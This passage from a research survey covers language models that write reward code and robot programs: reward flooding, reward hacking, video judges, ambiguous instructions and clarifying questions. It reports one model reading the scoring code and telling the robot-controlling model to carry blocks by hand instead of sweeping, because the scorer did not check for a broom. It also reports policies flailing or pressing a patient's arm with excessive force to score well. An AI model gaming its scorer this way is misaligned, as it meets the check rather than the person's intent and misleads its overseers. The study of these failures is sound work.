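In each round, the model received its previous code, the results, any warnings from these rules and a fixed list of common mistakes, then wrote a new version of the code. After up to three rounds, the researchers trained a new policy on the final reward. They repeated most conditions ten times.

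They found two common kinds of failure and a rarer third. The first, reward flooding, is the problem in the constructed example. In DoorKey 8×8, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one draft added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. Another draft gave sensible one-time bonuses for the key and the door but also added 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. That draft reached 29% success in its trial period. The final version, which dropped the holding bonus and made several other changes, reached 99%.

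The second kind of mistake is misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, and 0 means "turn left", but some drafts treated the numbers as compass directions. Such a mistake can reverse the task. In *RoboGen* (2023), a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot and writes their rewards. One task was to fold a chair, whose position the simulator stores as a joint angle. The model misinterpreted which angles meant "folded", so its reward encouraged the robot to unfold the chair.

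A person who inspected 155 of these tasks found six with faulty rewards or faulty divisions into subtasks, including the chair task. That rate is low, but it includes only the mistakes that someone noticed by reading. A follow-up, *Real-Time Verification of Embodied Reasoning for Generative Skill Acquisition* (2025), instead labels rewards for folding a chair as good or bad after trial runs. Its generated code returns a success flag along with the reward, so if both used the same misread angle, an unfolded chair would count as a success.

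The third and rarest kind is weak shaping, in which the bonuses are too small to make a difference. It is hard to tell apart from a training run that failed for another reason.

The table gives average success rates in per cent for five of the MiniGrid tasks.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot reward | Refined reward | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
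| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the last two tasks, agents did best without shaping. One-shot results on DoorKey varied very widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which means most drafts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. To see how much of this variation came from luck in training, Wang and colleagues trained policies on five reward functions with the same five random seeds each. The choice of reward function accounted for about 96% of the variation on DoorKey, with an interval from 66% to 100%. On KeyCorridor the estimate was 50% and far less certain.

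### What refinement adds

When refining rewards, the model saw the results of a trial run and the list of common mistakes, neither of which it had for the one-shot rewards in the table. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by withholding parts of the feedback. When the model received only the numbers from the trial run, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the fixed list of mistakes, without any warnings about the specific draft, raised the rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding those warnings brought the full system to 97.6% and 86.7%, but these last gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Aphale and Singh found something similar with robot programs, where instructions for the wrong failure helped about as much as instructions for the right one.

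If the list accounts for much of the improvement, the model could be given it from the start. In a stricter test, the first prompt contained complete documentation of the interface and the same advice about common mistakes. The test compared each refined reward with the draft it started from. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over ten pairs.

| Model | DoorKey 8×8, first draft | DoorKey 8×8, refined | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, refined |
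|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after a correction for testing six at once, which makes each test stricter because more comparisons give chance more opportunities to produce an impressive result. This is weaker evidence against refinement than it sounds. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement helped in four of the ten pairs and made no difference in the other six. With only four pairs that differ, the test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if all four point the same way, so this comparison could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The results are consistent with a modest benefit on some tasks and none on others.

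Better documentation helped with the second kind of failure. With the full description of the interface, no accepted reward function used an undocumented field or an invalid action. Writing three independent drafts with the original prompt and keeping the one that did best in a trial run also worked well, reaching 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor.

The warnings can also make reward code worse. Two of the robot tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah, have no success flag, so the system recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. Zero success combined with a high average reward, around 2,000, triggered the warning about collecting bonuses in every round, and the model responded by removing terms that had been helping. The researchers fixed this by switching the rule off for such tasks, but the refined rewards still did no better there than the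 one-shot ones.

### High scores for strange walking

Success is easier to define in MiniGrid, where the agent has to reach a goal, than in tasks where a humanoid has to walk. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies both kinds of task using BIRD, a shared software framework for methods like Eureka. Its developers implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, while CARD trained four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four benchmarks.

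They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine of the tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using task success as the fitness function,
- giving the model a summary of the results,
- letting the model see the last four turns of the search, and
- evaluating the policy as it was when it scored highest on its own reward, rather than as it was at the end of training.

All four are simple, and many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the developers' own, made no consistent difference.

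Two of the paper's authors then watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table shows the correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmark's own score, where 1 means that both put the clips in the same order and 0 means no relation.

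| Benchmark | Tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and so on | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot arm feeds, scratches or washes a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's scores were higher than the raters', averaging 0.33 against 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Assistax, the raters' scores were higher, at 0.45 against 0.24, because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. A low correlation therefore doesn't always mean that the benchmark is wrong. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.76.

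On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs while moving forward. This is reward hacking, and the benchmark's reward is at least partly at fault, because two simple programs earned similar scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. However, nearly every humanoid looked unnatural, including those with low scores, since 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible. The nine policies therefore show that a policy can score well on this benchmark without walking in any ordinary sense, but not that a higher score makes the walking worse.

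The force of a movement can matter more than how it looks. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Does the problem just move to the fitness function?

In a search like Eureka's, the instruction affects which rewards the model proposes, but the fitness function determines which are kept. One can therefore object that searching over reward code only moves the translation problem into the fitness function. The search can keep a reward that trains behaviour violating the instruction if the people who wrote the fitness function left out the relevant requirement.

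BIRD's developers measured how far the generated rewards were from the benchmarks' own rewards, using a distance that disregards potential-based shaping. The generated rewards were much closer than random ones, but they mostly got no closer over five rounds of search, and those that were closer did not train better policies. Evidently, quite different rewards can lead to equally high scores. It would be hard to tell from the code alone which reward is the right translation, so the choice depends on the fitness function.

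In an experiment by Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The benchmark's success test checks only whether the task's goal has been achieved. Eureka, which revised its rewards using numerical results alone, produced a humanoid that threw the package to the target. The model's instructions included "maintain contact", but the numerical results it received did not measure whether the humanoid did so.

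Li and colleagues mention a similar case in AnyTask, a system that generates training tasks for robots, where a search over rewards produced pushing when the task was to pick something up.

Moving the problem can still make it easier to solve. A test for whether an agent has reached a goal takes one line, while a reward that teaches it to get there took Claude Haiku 4.5 several attempts. For Meta-World's buttons and drawers, a simple success test also agrees well with what people see. The objection is strongest when the instruction specifies how to do the task, or when a person would take the right way of doing it for granted.

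### Judging behaviour instead of specifying it

The usual reply is that judging behaviour is easier than specifying it. Almost anyone can see that a humanoid hopping backwards isn't walking, even though few people could write a formula for walking. If so, a person or a model can serve as the fitness function by watching the policies and choosing among them.

The Reward Design Agent keeps Eureka's loop but replaces the fitness function with a judge that watches the robot:

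1. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), here GPT-5, divides the instruction into subtasks. For the package there were seven, including placing both hands on the back of the box.
2. After each round of training, it watches recordings of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score.
3. The average score decides which reward goes forward, and the model revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

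In one round, the humanoid leaned on the box and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and changed the reward for moving the box forward roughly to

forward reward = forward movement × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

The minimum is zero if either hand is off the box, so pushing the box with the torso no longer earned any reward for moving it. Over the whole search, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although it had delivered the package successfully almost from the start.

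Across four HumanoidBench tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka scored 0.47, though Eureka completed slightly more tasks. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction scores after watching videos. It comes from the same company as GPT-5 and may make some of the same misjudgements, which could explain part of the gap. A separate test makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding the video analysis to an otherwise similar version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. The success rate, which comes from the simulator rather than a model, also rose, from 55% to 83%.

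BIRD's developers found further support for the reply with ERA-U, a search method they built by adding five design choices to the Reward Design Agent. Claude Opus 5 judges the candidates from images, and the search never uses the benchmark's score. ERA-U still did better overall than most of the methods that could use that score, even when the developers excluded the tasks on which they had tuned ERA-U.

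But judging also has limits. The two raters mostly agreed about whether a policy had completed its task (correlation 0.83), but only moderately about whether it looked natural (0.54). Only about two dozen clips had ratings from both, so these figures are rough. When people disagree about what natural movement looks like, they can't give a search a single standard to optimize for. Vision models also make errors, and in this study Claude Opus 5 was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores.

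A judge also needs information about what matters in the task, and video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge measurements as well as images, such as the speed when the task is about speed, and ERA-U already gives its judge some of the simulator's data. Such data helps, but someone must first realize that force or speed matters, which is again part of specifying what the person wants.

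The instruction for the package had the same kind of help, because HumanoidBench comes without written instructions and Lee and colleagues included "maintain contact" when they wrote their own. The experiment shows that watching the robot helps a search meet the requirements stated in the instruction, but it doesn't test requirements that the instruction leaves out, such as not crushing the package.

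Other researchers try to write down more of the requirements before training starts. Li and colleagues describe an approach in which a model writes conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. A condition might require the force on the patient's arm to stay below 20 newtons until the arm withdraws. The system fits the numbers in these conditions to recordings of successful behaviour and discards any condition that the recordings don't support. This can remove a mistaken requirement, but it can't add one that the model left out, and it needs recordings of successful behaviour before the robot has learned the task.

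## Instructions with more than one reading

Writing a program for the instruction "Put the moka pot on the stove" means answering three kinds of questions that a person in the kitchen would settle without noticing.

- Which object or place? There may be two moka pots on the counter, and most stoves have four burners.
- How much, or how gently? The instruction gives no speed, no lifting height and no limit on how hard the gripper may squeeze the handle.
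- What counts as done? The pot may have to stand upright in the middle of a burner, or it may only have to rest somewhere on the stove. The person may also expect the robot to let go, move its arm away and light the gas.

A running program has to settle all of this, even when the English instruction leaves it open. The moka-pot program shown earlier called `find("burner of the stove")` and received one set of coordinates. On a stove with four burners, the burner used would therefore depend on what `find` returned, not on a choice by the person or the language model. The model set the speed by writing 0.05. The program ended as soon as the gripper opened, so the task counted as done at that point.

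*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary programming: "Return list with elements incremented by a number." If the function receives only the list, the code has to add some particular number. The paper defines ambiguity using H, the set of programs that meet the stated requirements, and H*, the set of programs the person would accept. A request is ambiguous when H* is only part of H. Here, a program that adds 1 and one that adds 2 both belong to H, and the instruction doesn't specify which belongs to H*.

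If an instruction leaves a number open, a careful programmer might make it an input, so that whoever calls the function chooses the value. This works for a robot too, but the value must be chosen before the arm can move.

### How often the choice decides the result

Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed runs of OpenRUA, in which Claude Opus 5 controls simulated robots through a terminal. They read the transcripts, compared the final state with the benchmark's success test, and assigned each failure to one cause.

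| Cause of failure | LIBERO-PRO | CaP-Bench | RoboCasa365 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test required something the instruction did not state | 42 | 1 | 36 | 79 |
| The test contradicted the instruction | 17 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| The agent ran out of time or turns on undocumented machine behaviour | 15 | 0 | 125 | 140 |
| The object or force was beyond the robot's limits | 12 | 0 | 63 | 75 |
| The agent made an error of its own | 18 | 6 | 76 | 100 |

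The first two rows make up 24% of all the failures, including 59 of the 104 on LIBERO-PRO's tabletop tasks but only 38 of the 302 on RoboCasa365's kitchen tasks. In the kitchens, the agent often failed because a freezer door swung shut or the robot's base slid, before the definition of "done" could affect the result. As agents get better at moving things, disagreements about the instruction will probably make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

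Only 59 of the agent's 800 runs on LIBERO-PRO's tasks were disputed. The agent succeeded in 87% of all runs, and the figure would have been about 94% if the disputed runs had counted as successes.

Most of the disputes are about when a task counts as done. In 14 runs, the agent pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped because a bottle was in the way, but the test required more than 140. In seven others, it laid a wine bottle along a groove in a rack so that the bottle wouldn't roll off. A person might well have preferred that placement, but the test required the bottle's base to be in a 22-millimetre band at the foot of the rack.

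One case is about which object. The instruction was to put the left of two identical moka pots on the stove. The agent worked out which way each of the seven cameras faced, picked a pot and set it down 1.2 millimetres from the centre of the burner. The benchmark's own files list that pot as the left one, but its success test checks the other. The agent failed this way in nine of ten runs. (Faulty tests are a problem in their own right, apart from ambiguity.)

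In all 59 disputed LIBERO-PRO runs, the agent ended with a message stating the criterion it had used. The robot had already finished by then, and the agent had no user to consult at any point. Its opening prompt told it to verify the result in its own way and then stop.

These counts depend on judgement and cover one model. For five of the 42 LIBERO-PRO runs in the first row, Chu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agent had left a drawer open by a gap too small for it to measure. But another review supports the same conclusion. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) attributes 61 of 142 failed trials to the agent itself and the rest to three other causes, including numerical criteria missing from the instruction and success tests based on a different reading of the instruction from the agent's.

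### Learning what the scorer wants

In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could learn to guess what an evaluator means. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and found that the instruction disagreed with the scoring code on 20 of the tasks.

In their experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs that moved the robot. In each of five rounds, the robot made five practice runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 then revised a library of skills and notes for the task. In one version, Opus 5.5 learned only whether each run had succeeded. In the other, it could also read the scoring code and the partial scores. GPT-6 Astra never saw the scoring code. Huang and colleagues then tested each library on 20 new layouts per task. Finally, they rewrote the scoring criteria to follow the instructions and scored the same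 runs with both the original and the rewritten criteria.

| Tasks and scoring | Success without access to the criteria (%) | Success with access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks whose criteria match the instruction | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| 16 tasks whose criteria don't match, original criteria | 27.8 | 51.6 |
| The same 16 tasks, rewritten criteria | 47.2 | 45.0 |

Access to the criteria helped only where they differed from the instruction. When the scoring followed the instruction, the difference was 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

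The clearest example is a task in which the robot presses each of two red buttons the number of times shown on that button's card, then presses a blue button to confirm. The original criteria require two blue presses, one after each group of red presses, while the rewritten criteria require a single blue press at the end. With access to the original rule, the library succeeded on all 20 layouts under the original criteria and on none under the rewritten ones. Without access, it succeeded on none under the original criteria and on 19 under the rewritten ones.

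In another task, the instruction is to pick up a broom, pass it to the robot's other hand, and sweep up some blocks. Opus 5.5 read the scoring code and found that it doesn't check for the broom. It wrote a note telling GPT-6 Astra to carry the blocks to the dustpan by hand instead of sweeping.

Rewriting the criteria also means choosing a reading, and Huang and colleagues made that choice themselves. One task is to declare a kong, a set of four matching tiles in mahjong. The original criteria require the robot to draw a replacement tile afterwards, and Huang and colleagues removed this requirement as a hidden rule. Mahjong players do draw a replacement after declaring a kong, so the instruction arguably implied it. With the original criteria for this task, the library with access would have led by 45.0% to 40.9% instead of trailing slightly. That is still far less than the original lead of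 24 points, but the exact result depends on a few debatable tasks. Three of them, including this one, account for 53 of the 64 successes that the library without access gained from the rewriting.

An agent told only that it "failed" learns that its reading was wrong, but not which reading is right. Sometimes the scene provides the missing information. When the robot had to build a tower from a set of parts, the leftover parts showed that the tower was incomplete, and both libraries reached 20 out of 20. But a failed run doesn't show that the blue button needs a second press.

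Reading the criteria gives an agent the missing answer for one scorer and one task, but it doesn't seem to make the agent better at interpreting the next instruction. On ten new tasks, agents succeeded in 71 of 200 runs with a library distilled from the versions with access to the criteria, 80 with one distilled from the versions without access, and 65 with no library. A kitchen robot has no scoring code to read, though it may be able to ask a person.

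### Asking when several options remain plausible

A robot needs a rule for when to ask for clarification, because constant questions are tiresome. KnowNo, a robot planning method from 2023, bases this rule on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a threshold. The language model lists a few possible actions and gives each a probability. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

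1. A person marks the right option for 19 earlier instructions. For each one, the system records the probability that the model had given to that option.
2. The designer decides how often the right option should stay on the list, say 80% of the time. The system sorts the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16 as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.25.
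3. For a new instruction, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks.

For the moka pot, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the front-left burner, 0.30 to the front-right, 0.15 to the back-left and 0.10 to the back-right. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks whether the person means the front-left or the front-right burner. If the probabilities had been 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, only one option would have passed, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

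A stricter designer might want the right option to stay on the list 95% of the time. The threshold is then the 19th and lowest probability, which might be 0.08. All four burners pass in the first case and two in the second, so the robot asks both times.

The method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model was often confident and wrong on the earlier instructions, the threshold drops and the robot asks more often. The guarantee holds only on average, over instructions that resemble the earlier ones, and not for any single request. It also depends on the robot's list of options. A robot that lists four burners without noticing that there are two pots will ask the wrong question. The method suits a choice between burners much better than a choice of speed, which has no natural list of options.

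CLARA, another method from 2023, has a language model sort commands into clear ones and ones that are ambiguous or impossible, then asks about the ambiguous ones. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea for a home robot that receives requests such as "bring me that". The robot tries to resolve the request by itself before it asks. For each object in the home, it estimates three probabilities, based on the words of the request, the area that "this" or "that" suggests, and the direction the person is pointing. It multiplies the three and passes the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which either picks one or asks a question. The robot asks only once, and if the answer doesn't identify the object, it takes the most likely one.

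The full system did about 1.3 times as well as versions without questions and sound localization when the robot could see the user at the start, and about twice as well when it couldn't. These gains include the benefit of turning towards the speaker's voice, so they don't show how much the questions contributed.

### Whether models ask useful questions

A threshold helps only if the model can think of the right question. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClarifyCodeBench* with 419 programming problems. They deleted one to three necessary facts from each problem and recorded a question that would recover each fact. At every turn, the model could ask one question or submit its program. GPT-4o judged whether the model's question matched a recorded one, and it agreed closely with human raters on a sample.

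The main score rewards models for asking the right questions early. A useful question on turn i earns

1 / log<sub>2</sub>(i + 1)

and the total is divided by the best total possible. If one fact is missing, a model scores 1 for asking about it first and 0.63 for asking about it second, after a useless question.

| Model | Questions asked per problem | Question score | Solved, full problem (%) | Solved, facts deleted but questions allowed (%) |
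|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 50.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 35.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 52.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 48.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 47.5 | 27.7 |

The problems needed 1.65 questions on average. Most models asked too few, and Gemini asked more than enough but often about the wrong things. When two facts were missing, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before answering did not improve its questions.

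The models were better at noticing a missing unit than a missing rule for breaking ties. Given instructions for a robot, a model might notice that a speed lacks a unit but miss that "the nearest cup" could mean either of two equally close cups. But this comparison is shaky. Three models each scored exactly 66.7% on units and 100% on numerical precision, which suggests that some types of ambiguity had only a few examples.

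All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how well current models ask questions. The question score also gives no credit to a model that correctly assumes the missing fact. GPT-5 asked fewer than half the necessary questions and still solved 78% as many problems as it did with nothing deleted, so its guesses must often have been right.

Training may partly explain why models often don't ask for clarification. Wu and colleagues argue that the examples used to teach models to follow instructions nearly always contain complete instructions, so models learn to always respond with code. They cite an earlier study in which code models went ahead without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. When they trained models on problems that a language model had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share of responses that asked for clarification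 rose by 40 percentage points and the share of good questions rose by 30.

### People often act first

A good assistant may not always ask which reading of an instruction was meant. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations between pairs of people in Minecraft. One person could see a target structure and described it to the other, who built it. The builders asked many questions, but almost never about what an ambiguous word referred to. The conversations contained 40 such ambiguities, and only one had a later question anywhere near it.

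Many of these ambiguities were harmless, as when someone said "that's perfect" without specifying what "that" was. In other cases, the builder guessed. One builder was told to use "the previous one" and picked the wrong block. After hearing "not the one you just placed", the builder fixed it and asked, "like that?" Builders usually checked afterwards. When they asked beforehand, they asked about details the instruction had left out, such as a block's colour or which way a row should run.

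In the study, Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, while people asked about none. The comparison is uneven because the language models were prompted to ask whenever an instruction was unclear. Nobody measured whether the models' questions would have led to better buildings.

Showing people the result and letting them correct it also works for robots. People using Text2Reward watched a simulated robot lie down the wrong way round, then told the system to turn it over. This works particularly well for questions of degree, since few people could specify in advance how fast a robot should carry a pot, but most could watch it and ask it to slow down. It works less well for force, which is hard to see, as with the robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm.

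### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

Guessing is cheap in Minecraft because a misplaced block takes a second to remove. Suppose a question costs the person 5 seconds of attention, and moving a pot from the wrong burner costs 20. A robot should ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If the robot has a 10% chance of picking the wrong burner, guessing wastes 0.1 × 20 = 2 seconds on average, and it should go ahead. At 40%, guessing wastes 8 seconds, and it should ask. If the stove is hot and a plastic lid is lying on one of the burners, a mistake might take ten minutes to clean up, so even a 10% chance of one wastes 60 seconds on average. KnowNo's threshold limits how often the right option drops off the list, but it doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so a designer would have to set a stricter one for hot stoves than for building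 blocks.

The robot can sometimes delay choosing between readings. If it doesn't know which burner the person means, it can start by grasping the pot, which it has to do in any case, and ask on the way. It can also look for an action that fits every plausible reading. A drawer pulled all the way out is open under any plausible definition, and the demonstrations recorded for the LIBERO drawer task typically ended at 156 of a possible 160 millimetres. But the agent that stopped early had reason to, because pulling further would have pushed the drawer into the bottle. Sometimes no action fits every reading, as when an instruction could mean pressing the blue button either once or twice.

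This calculation works only if the model considers more than one reading. Otherwise, the second reading gets no probability, and the calculation always favours going ahead. A partial remedy is for the agent to state its choices before it moves, such as "the left pot, on the front-left burner, upright". The person can read this in a few seconds, and the model doesn't have to identify which of its choices are doubtful. The OpenRUA agent wrote down its criterion in all 59 disputed LIBERO-PRO runs, but only at the end.

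## Information that never reaches the program

Suppose a robot setting a table puts a wine glass near the edge. A person says "not so close to the edge", and the model rewrites the program to put that glass ten centimetres further in. The next evening a model writes a new program for the same chore, and the robot puts the glass near the edge again because the new prompt doesn't include the person's remark.

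Anyone at that table knew which glass the person meant and why it had to move, so the instruction wasn't ambiguous. The program lacked that information. A clarifying question helps only if something in the model's input indicates that information is missing, and in a fresh session nothing does.

### Where the loss happens

A program gets information about the scene only through its perception functions. The coordinates from `find("wine glass")` don't show that the glass is full, and sometimes they are wrong. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that let go of objects too far above a surface because its depth estimate was off. A person watching could see the gap at once, but it was hard to detect from the camera images.

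Earlier turns of the conversation get lost if the model works from the latest message alone. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person helping a robot find a drawer handle by saying "move a little bit to the right" and then "a bit more". The second correction contains no direction, so the program needs a record of the robot's last move.

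People also tend to leave out the reason for their advice. In the same example, the robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and reaches for the scissors, so the person tells it to open the drawer first because it has only one arm. A system that stores this reason, and not just the order of the steps, can apply the advice beyond drawers and work out that it must put down a plate before opening a cupboard. For the wine glass, the right distance depends on the reason. Ten centimetres may be enough if someone might brush past the table, but not if a small child can reach the glass.

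Advice holds only under certain conditions, which people rarely state. For example, Zha and colleagues' robot had to learn that the white shelf was full, which stops being true when somebody takes out a few books.

### Instructions spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that giving a model the whole conversation often isn't enough to preserve earlier turns. They split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces. One instruction was to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, a simulated user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names the artists, and later says how long to play each.

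Fifteen models received the instructions in three forms: the original, a list of its pieces in one message, and the same pieces sent one message at a time. Average performance was 39% lower with separate messages than with the original. It was only about 5% lower with the list, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The table shows success rates in per cent for the two tasks closest to robot programming.

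| Model | Python functions, one message | Python functions, several messages | Function calls, one message | Function calls, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 68.1 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 | 33.3 |

The models often wrote a full answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on that answer. They also relied more on the first and last messages than on the ones in between. A premature answer is a bigger problem with a robot, which may already have moved something.

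The results also became erratic. For the same instruction, good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gap was still around 30 points when the model always chose the most likely next piece of text, as Code as Policies did.

The set-up is somewhat artificial, because people don't usually give exactly one fact per message. But in a smaller test with the same two models, performance dropped even when the instruction was split across just two messages. The scoring also favored the conversations, since each was scored on its best attempt while the single-message version allowed only one, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper.

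Newer models still show the drop, though it may be smaller. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, compared with an earlier average of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article doesn't name the models, and its headline gives 33% as a maximum while its text compares it with the earlier average.

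*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same design with 750 questions that require combining several facts. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 17% less accurately on average when the question came in pieces and they had no documents to consult. When a search system supplied documents, the loss was 11.7% if it searched with all of the user's messages and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. The latest message can be a poor search query by itself, for example when it refers to "that film" without naming it. Most of the ten were open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, so the averages are weak evidence about the largest current models.

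Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups in *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier turns and may have marked down answers that correctly reused them. The follow-ups were also different requests. So the problem persisted in 2026, but its size for the strongest models is uncertain.

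In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute models' poor performance in these conversations to a gap between what the user intends and how the model interprets it, rather than a lack of capability. Laban and colleagues' list test fits this view, since the same models did well when they received the same pieces all at once.

It also suggests a simple remedy: restating all the instructions before the model writes its program. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated every piece of the instructions, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, about halfway to its single-message score of 93.0%. Repeating the earlier pieces in every message raised it only to 65.3%. In both cases the model's own earlier attempts stayed in the conversation. A robot system could leave them out by collecting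 the person's requests and putting them in a new prompt, much as Laban's team advises users to do when a chat goes wrong.

### Turning corrections into stored knowledge

Restating the conversation doesn't help the next evening, when the conversation is gone. Zha and colleagues built DROC (Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections) to keep what a robot learns from corrections. It uses GPT-4 throughout:

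1. A person interrupts the robot with a correction. GPT-4 decides whether it concerns the plan, such as the order of steps, or a single movement.
2. If it concerns a movement, GPT-4 decides which part of the history it depends on. "Keep going" depends on the last action, while "move right a little bit" doesn't depend on any. The next prompt includes only the relevant part, because a full history tends to bury it.
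3. GPT-4 writes a new plan or new code. It interprets "forward" relative to the object, so that the gripper moves towards the drawer, and scales "a little bit" to the object's size.
4. Once the step succeeds, GPT-4 reads the exchange and stores whatever might be useful again, such as a grip position, a preference or a limit of the robot.
5. For a new task, GPT-4 picks out stored tasks with similar descriptions, and the system compares images of the objects. The words "open the bottom drawer" don't show whether the drawer has a knob or a horizontal handle, which need different grips.

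The researchers tested DROC on a real robot arm. On five tasks that involved correcting the robot's movements, it needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies in the first round, and few or none after two rounds with changed objects or positions. Three of the paper's authors gave these corrections. They knew what the system could handle, so an ordinary user might have to give more.

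In the tests of plan corrections, the robot had to apply what it learned in one task to another. The comparison system stored whole plans without extracting anything from them. The table shows the average number of corrections in the second task.

| What the robot had to remember | Example | DROC | Stored plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference | The user wants stationery in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
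| A limit on what is feasible | The robot has one hand | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| A common-sense rule | Clothes of the same type go together | 0 | 1.5 |
| A fact about the scene | The white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The results point in a consistent direction, but they come from only seven tasks with three trials each. Facts about the scene are also the most likely to go out of date. DROC updates its record of an object after the robot acts on the object or a person comments. It doesn't check the record with a camera, because the open vision models that Zha and colleagues tried were too sensitive to viewpoint. If somebody empties a shelf without telling the robot, the robot will presumably keep treating it as full.

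### Training a model on its past lessons

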